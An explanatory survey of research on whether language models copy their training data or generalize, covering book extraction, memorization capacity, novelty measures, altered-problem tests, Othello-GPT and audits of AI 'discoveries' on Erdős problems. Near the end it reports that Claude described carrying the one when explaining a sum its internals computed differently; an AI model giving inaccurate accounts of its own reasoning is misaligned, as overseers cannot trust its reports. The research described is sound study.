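In 34 of the 45 attempts, the researchers recovered 10% of the book or less, even though they had mostly picked books they knew Llama 3.1 70B had memorized. A random choice of books would presumably have produced much lower figures. But the figures are only a minimum for each model. GPT-4.1 kept stopping at the end of the first chapter, and it produced more when the researchers started again at each new chapter. They also used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. As a control, they tried a novel from July 2025, which was too recent for any of the four models to have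 seen, and none could continue it.

The table leaves out output that told the same story in other words. For example, when GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, it kept the characters and the plot but wrote its own sentences.

### False alarms and missed copies

A careless measure can overstate how much a model copies. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study, reported that after some extra training, commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper, who works on rival measures, disputes this figure. The study counted every run of five words that matched the book anywhere, so a phrase like "two cups on the table" would count everywhere it occurred in the book.

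The study's prompts also contained detailed summaries that followed the order of the original excerpts and were about half as long, and the models answered each prompt 100 times. For one book, that produces about 100 times as much text as the book contains. Cooper agrees that the study found some real copies, hundreds of words long, and thinks extra training could well bring out much more memorized text. He objects that nobody can tell how much of the headline figure is coincidence.

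The usual remedy is to compare the result with the model's output on text it has not seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that when the prompt contains the text, capable models reproduce new passages about as often as training passages, so success on training passages alone does not prove memorization. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OLMo 3 32B, an open model, completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions from its training data almost word for word. A reference model used as a control completed 1.2%, either because it had seen nearly identical code elsewhere or because programmers write much of that code in the same way. By the study's stricter test, OLMo had memorized only 0.5% of the functions.

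Searches can also miss copies. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers made many damaged versions of a text, replacing random tokens at different places so that no long run of the original survived in any version. After brief training on these versions, models could write out the original, which a search of the training data would not have found.

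### Why a model can't store everything

Extraction depends on finding the right prompt, so failing to extract a passage does not prove that the model hasn't memorized it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much a model can memorize.

Researchers trained small language models on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Without the model, each string takes a known number of bits to write down. Someone who has the trained model can write it in fewer bits, because the model predicts parts of it. The difference is the amount the model has stored. The researchers gave the models more and more strings until the total stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice the numerical precision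 raised the average only from 3.51 bits to 3.83.

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, which they put at about 7 terabytes. At their rate, the model's capacity is

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes,

or about 0.05% of its training data. The 7 terabytes already assumes heavy compression, since it allows less than half a byte per token. Plain text would take up several times more space, and the share would be smaller still.

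The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter to larger models is an extrapolation. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. The 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk, so it could store less than half a percent of the data even if it held nothing but training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could hold 450 gigabytes, or about 6% of the same 7 terabytes. It would also need some of that room for everything else it has learned, such as grammar and arithmetic.

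The limit still leaves room for many individual books. By the same arithmetic, Llama 3.1 70B could store about 31 gigabytes. At the same rate of compression, the first *Harry Potter* takes up roughly 50 kilobytes, so the model could hold some 600,000 novels of that length if it stored nothing else. A model can therefore memorize a popular book while retaining almost none of the rest of its training data.

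Morris and colleagues also think that capacity explains when models begin to generalize. In their experiments on real text, models memorized until they reached capacity, then started to replace particular passages with general patterns. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found the opposite order in an artificial language with 60 words in six categories, where only certain sequences of categories were grammatical. Early in training, the models' predictions improved equally for sentences they had seen and grammatical sentences they had not, approaching the level expected from perfect knowledge of the grammar. Later, the larger models began to favor the sentences they had seen and got worse at predicting the unseen ones. The two studies used very different data, and neither changes the upper limit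 on storage.

### What models copy in ordinary use

The best test of the copying version of the claim is a sample of ordinary output, because most people who use a chatbot aren't trying to extract a novel. In 2021, Thomas McCoy and colleagues used a set of tests called RAVEN to check text generated by four models, including GPT-2, for *n*-grams (runs of *n* words) that occurred in the training data. They did the same with human writing from outside the training data, since people reuse phrases too.

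The models' short phrases were less original than those of the human writers, but their longer runs of words and sentence structures were about as original, or more so. Occasionally a model copied a passage of more than 1,000 words. RAVEN gave little information about the quality of the new text. When the researchers read it, they found that GPT-2's new sentences were mostly grammatical but quite often contradicted themselves.

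In 2024, William Merrill and colleagues found nearly the reverse in Pythia, a family of open models. For runs of more than four words, the models were less original than people, and larger models were less original than smaller ones. The two studies used different models and training data, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but together they show that it isn't safe to generalize that models copy less than people do.

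Chatbots reuse existing text more than people do when they answer ordinary requests. Michael Aerni and colleagues (2025) asked popular chatbots for things like letters and tutorials and looked for runs of at least 50 characters (about ten words) that also appeared on the web. For some kinds of request, such runs made up as much as 15% of the output, far more than when people did the same tasks. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) points out that this study compared the output with a snapshot of the web instead of the models' own training data. By Cooper's standard, ten words are also too few to prove memorization. The 15% figure is therefore better evidence of how much familiar wording chatbots use than of how much training data they have stored.

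With open models, the comparison can be exact. *ParaPO* (2025) examined creative writing by two versions of Tulu 3, an open chatbot with 8 billion parameters. In the version post-trained only on examples of good answers, about 17% of the text overlapped with the training data in runs of 11 words. The figure was 9% for the finished chatbot, which had been through more post-training.

Barmina and colleagues searched the full training data of three open models for matches with their output. The longest run of text that an output shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens when the prompt was an everyday sentence, and 25 to 32 tokens when the prompt was the start of a training document. At most 3 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of 50 tokens or more.

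With no prompt, or only a common word such as "The", the models copied about as much as they did when the researchers tried to extract text, and sometimes more. Most of the copied text was software licenses, code and templates, which appear repeatedly in the training data. But the researchers' prompts differ from real conversations, and the three models were not among the leading chatbots.

A model's high confidence in its output is not a reliable sign that it is copying. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had a Pythia model continue snippets of Wikipedia articles, and picked out every run of six tokens in which it gave each token a probability of at least 90%. Of these 4,701 runs, 59% did not occur in the training data. The share with no match was a third for texts about drugs, where long names recur, and three quarters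 for nuclear physics. Some of the missing matches may be errors, because the search tool cut words into tokens differently from the model. Many of the runs also repeated parts of the prompt.

### Copying the meaning

All of these studies compare words, so they would count a close paraphrase as new. That matters for Chiang's "blurry JPEG" comparison, because he thought of the model as paraphrasing. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how new a text's meaning is in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*.

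The researchers used a program that turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They ran it on the entire training data of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, and looked up the 100 passages closest to each output. A second program then compared the output with those passages in finer detail.

The raw scores mean little because any sensible text about photosynthesis will resemble other texts about photosynthesis. So Davydov and colleagues divided each score by the score of human writing from outside the training data. A result of 1 means the model's text is as close to its training data as that human writing is.

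When the models continued a 1,000-token passage from Reddit or a scientific paper, SmolLM scored about 1, and SmolLM2 slightly higher. Without a passage to continue, both stayed closer to their training data, especially in short outputs. Longer outputs moved further from it, which a model reciting a stored document would not do. The method also found resemblances over much longer stretches than word matching had, so the word-matching studies probably underestimate reuse. Training the models to follow instructions made their output more novel.

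High embedding similarity doesn't prove that one text came from the other, because two independent explanations of the same fact will also score as similar. Embeddings also make nonsense look highly novel. For tasks with known answers, Davydov and colleagues dealt with this by counting only correct answers. The largest model they tested had only 1.7 billion parameters.

### Which documents shape an answer

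A passage can resemble a model's answer without having caused it, and a document can influence an answer without resembling it. The direct way to find out would be to retrain the model without the document and see what changes, but that costs far too much to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without any retraining. In simplified form, the influence of a document *d* on an answer *a* is

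influence ≈ *g*(*a*) · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(*d*).

Here *g*(*a*) is the change in the model's parameters that would most quickly make the answer more probable, and *g*(*d*) is the same for the document. *H* describes how sensitive the model's overall error is to parameter changes in each direction. The influence is large if learning from the document changes the parameters in the same way as learning the answer would.

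In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues used this method on two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked the models factual questions and simple math questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

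For the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. Different facts also depended on different documents. This is roughly what one would expect if a model retrieves stored facts.

For the mathematical questions, by contrast, the most influential documents almost never contained the answer or the intermediate steps. But a document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others too. The researchers found that many of these documents showed how to do the calculation, as a formula or in computer code, and called this procedural knowledge. The models seem to have learned a method from many demonstrations and applied it to new numbers, much as in the earlier example of adding two long numbers that nobody had added before.

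The study's 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so a more influential page with the exact answer might have been outside it. Influence functions are also approximations, and the problems were school mathematics. A defender of the familiar-task version could accept every result, since the models were using methods shown many times in their training data.

In a 2025 follow-up, Siqi Kou and colleagues applied influence functions to the worked solutions that developers use in post-training. They found that hard mathematics problems improved a model's programming as well as its mathematics. A model cannot copy code from an algebra solution, so it must have learned something more general than the text of those examples.

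### How the copying version fares

The claim that AI copies its training data is true of some passages. The *Harry Potter* text that Llama 3.1 70B reproduces is a copy by any reasonable standard, and so is a software license that a model prints unprompted. These cases matter to copyright lawyers, and courts have already disagreed about them. According to Lemley and Cooper, a German court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself a copy of its training images.

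But the copying version of the claim is that most of the output is copied, and that is false. By the highest of these estimates, about a sixth of a chatbot's text in ordinary use consists of runs of words that also occur in its sources, and most of those runs are short. Outsiders can't search the training data of the leading commercial models, so the direct evidence comes from smaller, open ones.

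Even rare copying can distort the evidence about the other versions of the claim, most obviously through contamination. Neither kind of search would reliably catch a borrowed idea or proof that the model had paraphrased. Finding those takes people who know the field.

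## Tests on altered and unseen problems

A search of the training data can miss a paraphrased answer, so some researchers instead take a task that a model does well and alter one detail so that no remembered answer fits but the reasoning stays the same. A model that has learned the method should do about as well as before, while one that relies on remembered answers or familiar wording should do much worse. The drop in accuracy roughly measures how much the model depends on familiarity, which is what the familiar-task version of the recombination claim is about.

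### Adding in base 7

In base 10, 66 + 50 is 116. In base 7, columns carry at seven instead of ten, so no digit is larger than 6. The right-hand column gives 6 + 0 = 6. The next gives 6 + 5 = 11, which is one seven and four left over, so the solver writes 4 and carries 1, for an answer of 146. Converting to base 10 confirms this. The base-7 number 66 is 6 × 7 + 6 = 48, and 50 is 5 × 7 = 35. Their sum is 83, which equals 1 × 49 + 4 × 7 + 6.

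*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) gives an example of a base-7 addition problem whose correct answer is 146. It reproduces answers that reach 146 by adding directly in base 7 and others that convert to base 10 and back. A model that simply recited ordinary addition would answer 116, which is a valid base-7 number but the wrong answer.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of test well known. It tested four models on altered versions of 11 tasks. GPT-4, the strongest of the four, got all 1,000 two-digit additions right in base 10 but only 23% in base 9. Asking it to think step by step raised the base-9 score to 39%. It had mostly understood the instruction to use base 9, since it could name the next number in that base about 90% of the time.

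Other tasks showed similar drops. GPT-4 predicted the output of Python programs correctly 74% of the time, but only 25% when the researchers said that the language counted positions in a list from one instead of zero. Its accuracy at judging whether chess openings were legal fell from 88% to 54% when the knights and bishops swapped starting places. Random guessing would give 50%. Its score fell less on logic puzzles with absurd premises, such as "All corgis are reptiles", from 99% to 83%.

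GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. This difference is hard to explain unless familiarity matters. But with 16 worked examples in the prompt, its base-9 score rose to 88%, which means that much of the failure was not due to a lack of ability. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and that a model can do some of both.

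A single score can also hide what kind of failure it is. Suppose a model gets a quarter of its base-7 sums right. It might always solve the same quarter, or it might have a one-in-four chance on every sum. In the second case, the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.25)³² ≈ 99.99%,

while in the first case more tries don't help at all. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight reasoning models 32 tries at each of a set of additions and multiplications in bases 7 and 10. Models with similar accuracy on the first try sometimes differed greatly in how many problems they eventually solved. Most altered-problem studies report only the first number.

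### Rare ciphers and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether next-token training affects performance on tasks that seem unrelated to it. One task was decoding a shift cipher, in which the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common on internet forums, a shift of 3 is famous because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 1 is the usual textbook example. Decoding is equally simple for any shift, but GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and only 2% with a shift of 2. Given a shift-2 message that read "Well, if they don't come, so be it", it produced "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

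That wrong answer is revealing because it is nearly English. McCoy and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule, by which

P(message | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | message) × P(message).

A system that has learned the cipher exactly rules out every message except the right one, so it doesn't matter how common the message is. If the system has learned the cipher only roughly, several messages remain possible and it tends to choose the most ordinary-sounding one. It should therefore do worse when the correct answer is an odd sentence, even though the rule is the same. As predicted, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences and 13% of scrambled ones when the shift was 13.

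In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's models to reason at length before answering. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks had disappeared. When asked to make an acronym from the second letters of a list of words, o1-preview scored 99.9%, against 100% for first letters. But its accuracy in decoding ciphers still ranged from 92% when the answer was a likely sentence to 47% when it was an unlikely one. The gap also returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words into reverse alphabetical order when they all began with "i". For ciphers and acronyms, the model wrote much more hidden reasoning for the rare version, even where it scored the same on both.

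### Apple's school problems

The most widely quoted of these experiments came from Apple. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested 25 models, reported that scores consistently fell on the new versions, and suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data.

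GSM-Symbolic also tested models on maths problems with added clauses that should make no difference. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, yet some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Scores on such problems fell by up to 65%. Some of the added clauses could reasonably affect the answer, though, and newer models' scores fall far less when those questions are left out.

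Re-testing has weakened the evidence for the smaller drop from changed names and numbers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-tested 20 of the 25 models. A model's score on only 100 original problems can be several points too high or too low by luck, so the paper used a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant drop. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Apple's team had said that the range did not increase significantly. Adjusting for the size of the numbers removed the drop in four of the eight.

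In five of the eight models, the drop vanished when the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt. Only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, left them with no explanation other than learned patterns. All 20 models were open and had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the re-test is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. Apple's own results had already given a hint about leading models, however, since GPT-4o's score hardly changed on the new versions.

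People still cite the original finding in its strong form. For example, Mossel (2026) wrote in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that changing names or numbers makes performance collapse, and took this as evidence of "approximate retrieval".

### Blocks by another name

That phrase comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, whose *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) contrasted a language model with a database. A database returns exactly what someone stored, while a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, so it can't guarantee a perfect copy or avoid mixing sources. He thought this process explained both the models' creativity and their hallucinations, and that people easily mistake it for reasoning.

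His group's main evidence came from a block-stacking puzzle. Under the rules in *PlanBench* (2022), the solver can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. In one example from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a yellow block sits on an orange one and a red block on a blue one, and the goal is to get orange onto red. GPT-4 moved the yellow block to the table, moved the red block there too, and then put orange on red. The plan works, but moving the red block was unnecessary.

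The researchers then renamed the terms in the puzzles, so that picking up a block became "attack" and putting it down became "succumb", and spelled out the rules in the new words. The renaming makes no difference to a traditional planning program. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of 600 plain puzzles and that none reached 5% on the renamed ones. Even when the prompt included a translation back into blocks, GPT-4 solved only 10%.

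They also tested o1-preview in the week after its release. It solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles, 52.8% of the renamed ones and 37.3% when the new names were random strings. It solved only 24% of the plain puzzles that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers made the goal impossible, it usually produced a plan anyway. Still, although they had doubted that such models could reason, they described o1 as an "approximate reasoner". They had considered earlier models approximate retrievers.

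Later models can solve nearly all of the original puzzles. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% without outside help on four PlanBench sets, two of them with disguised names.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, therefore ran a much harder test. They generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, including block puzzles with up to 477 blocks, and made an altered version by replacing all the names with random strings. The models worked without tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

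| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The best traditional planner in the comparison solved 234 either way, using only one processor and usually a few seconds. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, from their structure alone, which might have helped it. But on the four kinds it never recognised, its total fell only from 141 to 134, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

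### What a remaining drop shows

A model that could only recite would do no better than chance whenever the recited answer was wrong. GPT-4 came close to chance on the chess problems with swapped pieces, as did GPT-4.1 on the randomly named planning problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far above chance on the planning problems. Its score fell from 245 to 231 when the names were randomized, which shows that familiar names help the model but not that it needs them.

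Some of the drop may occur because the altered problem is harder. Converting 66 and 50 out of base 7 and back takes more steps than adding them, and each step can introduce an error. Bases can also differ in difficulty for a neural network with no earlier training that favors one base. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), networks that learned the rule "multiply by three and add one" needed several times as many examples in base 8 as in base 6. When the rule was "multiply by five and add one", the easy bases were multiples of five. These differences came from how carrying works in each base.

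Familiar names in a problem also help the solver. A solver who reads "truck" does not have to work out that it can be in only one city at a time. People use this kind of help too. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most fail when the cards show letters and numbers, but most succeed when the rule is about who is old enough to drink beer. Failing the first version does not show that a person cannot reason at all.

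The drop still matters for anyone relying on a model, because real work includes many unfamiliar cases. *MemoReason* (2026) kept the task the same but replaced familiar people and things with fictitious ones, and models did worse on the fictitious versions. So a mild form of the familiar-task version is true. Models are less accurate on rare problems, or at least need more effort to solve them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, wrote far more reasoning for the randomly named problems than for the ordinary ones. The strong form, that models succeed only on familiar tasks, does not fit the later results.

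### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, some of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks take 127 moves and 10 disks take 1,023.

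"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles of increasing size. The models did well on small puzzles but solved almost none of the large ones, and giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help much. Claude could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within about five in a river-crossing puzzle that needed far fewer moves in total. The paper suggests this may be because large river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would fit the view that models do better on familiar tasks.

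Alex Lawsen and Anthropic's Claude Opus, which Lawsen listed as an author, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The paper objected that models had to write out every move, and that some wrote in their answers that they were stopping to keep the list short. It also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen and Claude found that models could write a short program to solve a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi.

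The second objection is correct, but the first is only partly right. At roughly ten tokens a move, a 10-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000. Models were failing on puzzles whose full solutions would have fit. Lawsen later said he had written the piece as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

However, accuracy can collapse steeply without a sudden loss of reasoning. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete 127 moves without a mistake about 28% of the time and 1,023 moves about three times in 100,000 attempts. A person copying out a thousand moves by hand would probably make mistakes too, but could check the work.

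In July 2025, a Spanish team led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela repeated two of the puzzles, with results that partly supported both sides. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could give the solution in stages, so output limits did not fully explain the failures. But when the team used only river-crossing puzzles that have a solution, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs.

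In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. They used a small OpenAI model, gave each call the rule for choosing a move, asked for only one move at a time, and took a vote among several answers. Liu and colleagues' analysis of such chains shows how strict the requirement is. To finish *N* steps with probability 1 − *δ* when no one can repair an error, the error rate among accepted steps must stay below

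1 − (1 − *δ*)^(1/*N*).

A 90% chance of completing a million steps without an error requires an error rate of about one in ten million per step. Voting made that error rate possible. Following a given rule a million times isn't originality, but the experiment does show that the collapse came from unreliable execution, which developers can fix, and that it was a poor guide to what systems built on these models could do.

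### Contests held after training ended

Altered problems still resemble their originals. Mossel argues that as long as companies keep their training data secret, outsiders cannot tell whether an answer came from reasoning or from someone else's work. He suggests comparing how models do on older and newer knowledge. Mathematics contests allow roughly that comparison, because organisers keep the problems secret until the contest, so a model whose training ended before then cannot have seen them.

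MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, tests models on contests soon after they take place. Its researchers found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, an American qualifying exam, on which some models did suspiciously better than on the 2025 exam. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos found that even the 2025 exam had some questions very similar to ones already online.

Harder contests require full proofs. In March 2025, MathArena's experts graded models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad within days of the contest. Every model scored under 5% except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was released shortly afterwards and scored about 25%. Many observers concluded from the first results that models had done well on earlier tests by memorization.

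Four months later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Many forecasters had expected this to take longer. Both models worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit and solved five of the six problems. Nearly all the human contestants also failed to solve the sixth, a tiling problem. Olympiad coordinators graded Google's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model publicly available at the time, scored 13, too low for a bronze medal. In spring 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview scored about 98% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 42% for its earlier Opus 4.6.

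These results rule out memorized answers as the explanation, but they are less helpful in deciding what counts as a familiar problem. Olympiad problems draw on known techniques, and Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems along with general hints. Contestants prepare in much the same way. A defender of the familiar-task version could still say that every olympiad problem is close to an older one, but "close" would then include problems that most trained mathematicians could not solve in the time allowed.

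### Inside a model that plays Othello

All of these tests measure a model's answers, but the stitching version is also a claim about what happens inside the model. That is hard to check in a large chatbot, but researchers can train a small model on data they know completely and then examine its internal workings.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a language model on unseen games of Othello, in which players place disks on an eight-by-eight grid and flip the opponent's disks that they trap. They trained the model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made of random legal moves. It saw only lists of moves, written as the names of squares, and learned to predict the next one. The team did not give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. Its top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 times. To rule out memorization, the team trained another copy without any games that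 began with one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on games that began with that move, this copy did almost as well.

The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a model with random internal numbers. This shows that Othello-GPT's internal activity contains information about the board, but a sceptic could say that the model doesn't use it.

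So the researchers changed the model's internal activity until the probe read one square as holding a disk of the other color, and let the model continue. Its predictions switched to the moves that would be legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in the training data. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found a simpler form of the same representation. The model records each square as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white, and adding a fixed set of numbers to its activity flips a square.

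The strong version of the stitching claim is that next-token training cannot produce an internal model of anything, and Othello-GPT refutes that. Critics reply that Othello is a tiny closed world with exact rules, and that 20 million games cover it far more thoroughly than any text covers real life. Others have found that the model computes the state of the board through many narrow rules of thumb instead of a single procedure.

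In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi routes in New York, and it gave valid directions nearly every time. But the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. They also found that an Othello model trained on random games represented the game much more coherently than one trained on championship games, presumably because good players never reach most of the possible positions.

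### How a small network learned to add

Addition is an even clearer case, because researchers have worked out the method that one network learned. In 2023, Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums.

A model trained on a set of sums soon got all of them right but failed on sums it hadn't seen, which is pure memorization. Its score on unseen sums stayed poor for thousands more rounds of training, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking". The training procedure penalized large internal numbers, which favored a compact rule over thousands of separately stored answers.

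The rule turned out to be trigonometry. The network turned each number into an angle, as if placing it on a clock face, and combined the two angles with the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

where *w* sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. It did this for about five values of *w* and chose the answer on which they agreed best. When the researchers removed those five components, the network failed. When they removed everything else, it did slightly better on unseen sums, because they had deleted the leftover memorized answers. The measurements also showed that the trigonometric method had been forming gradually well before the score jumped.

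A network trained on nearly a third of all the possible questions in its task is very different from a chatbot, and other networks trained on the same task have learned different methods. Large language models don't seem to add this neatly. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the total, another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one. Claude had taken its explanation, but not its method, from what people write about addition. The part of the model that adds a 6 and a 9 was also active in text with no plus sign, for instance when Claude had to work out the year of a journal volume from the year the journal began.

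## Expert checks of whether AI output is new

A model's correct answer to an unseen question may be new, or a person may have published it decades ago. Text searches miss paraphrased ideas, so experts have to look for the older source themselves. When they have, a good deal of AI output that seemed new has turned out to be old, especially on questions few people had cared about.

### Ten solutions that already existed

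The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems when he died in 1996. In 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website to collect them. By early 2026 it listed 1,179 problems and marked 41% as solved.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found published papers that solved them. Bloom, whose site listed the problems as open, objected that the announcement misrepresented the result, and Weil deleted it. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) defines "open" on Bloom's site as meaning roughly that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a solution and did not find one. GPT-5's search was still useful because it found papers that Bloom had missed.

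### An audit of 700 problems

Feng's team, which included Google DeepMind researchers and university mathematicians, had a much larger set of results to check. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia checked its own answers and returned 212 that it judged might be correct. The mathematicians then graded these:

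| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Correct, by pointing to a published solution | 5 |
| Correct, but people then found an older solution | 4 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

Aletheia correctly answered the intended question 13 times, and nine of those answers already existed. The other four appeared to be new, but two of them settle only one part of a problem with several parts. Feng and colleagues thought that none of the four would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. The best one, for problem 1051, proves that certain infinite sums are irrational. They called it "slightly non-trivial" and noted that it uses a classical idea.

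The team at one point counted nine new solutions. The number fell as they searched the literature, again when they showed the results to outside experts, and again after they published the first version of their paper. Each time, the number fell because someone found an older source, not because of a mathematical error. Searching for those sources and working out the intended meaning of each problem took the team longer than any other step.

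Checking correctness was not entirely objective either. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051 accepted it. The fifth rejected it because it justified an important step only by mentioning "standard comparison theorems". They argued but never agreed, so the team used the answer from another run.

Human mathematicians rarely announce results that turn out to be old. Feng and colleagues think AI does so on these problems because the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention. Problem 1089, for example, was answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. The answer to Problem 333 follows from a theorem that Erdős had published with a colleague before he posed the problem. The audit is therefore better evidence that these problems were obscure than that they were hard.

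### Subconscious plagiarism

When Aletheia gave a solution that someone had already published, the team read its written reasoning to see whether it had looked the solution up. In four cases it had not, but it could still have learned the solution during training and reproduced it without any sign of its source. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism".

Problem 397 shows how hard this is to detect. Let C(*m*) be the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*, so C(2) is 6 and C(3) is 20. The problem asks whether products of such numbers, with every *m* different, can be equal in only finitely many ways. Aletheia answered no, because this equation holds for every whole number *k* from 3 upward:

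C(*k*) × C(2*k* − 2) × C(8*k*² − 8*k* + 2) = C(*k* − 1) × C(2*k*) × C(8*k*² − 8*k* + 1).

For *k* = 3, the left side is 20 × 70 × C(50) and the right side is 6 × 924 × C(49). Since C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), both sides equal 5,544 × C(49).

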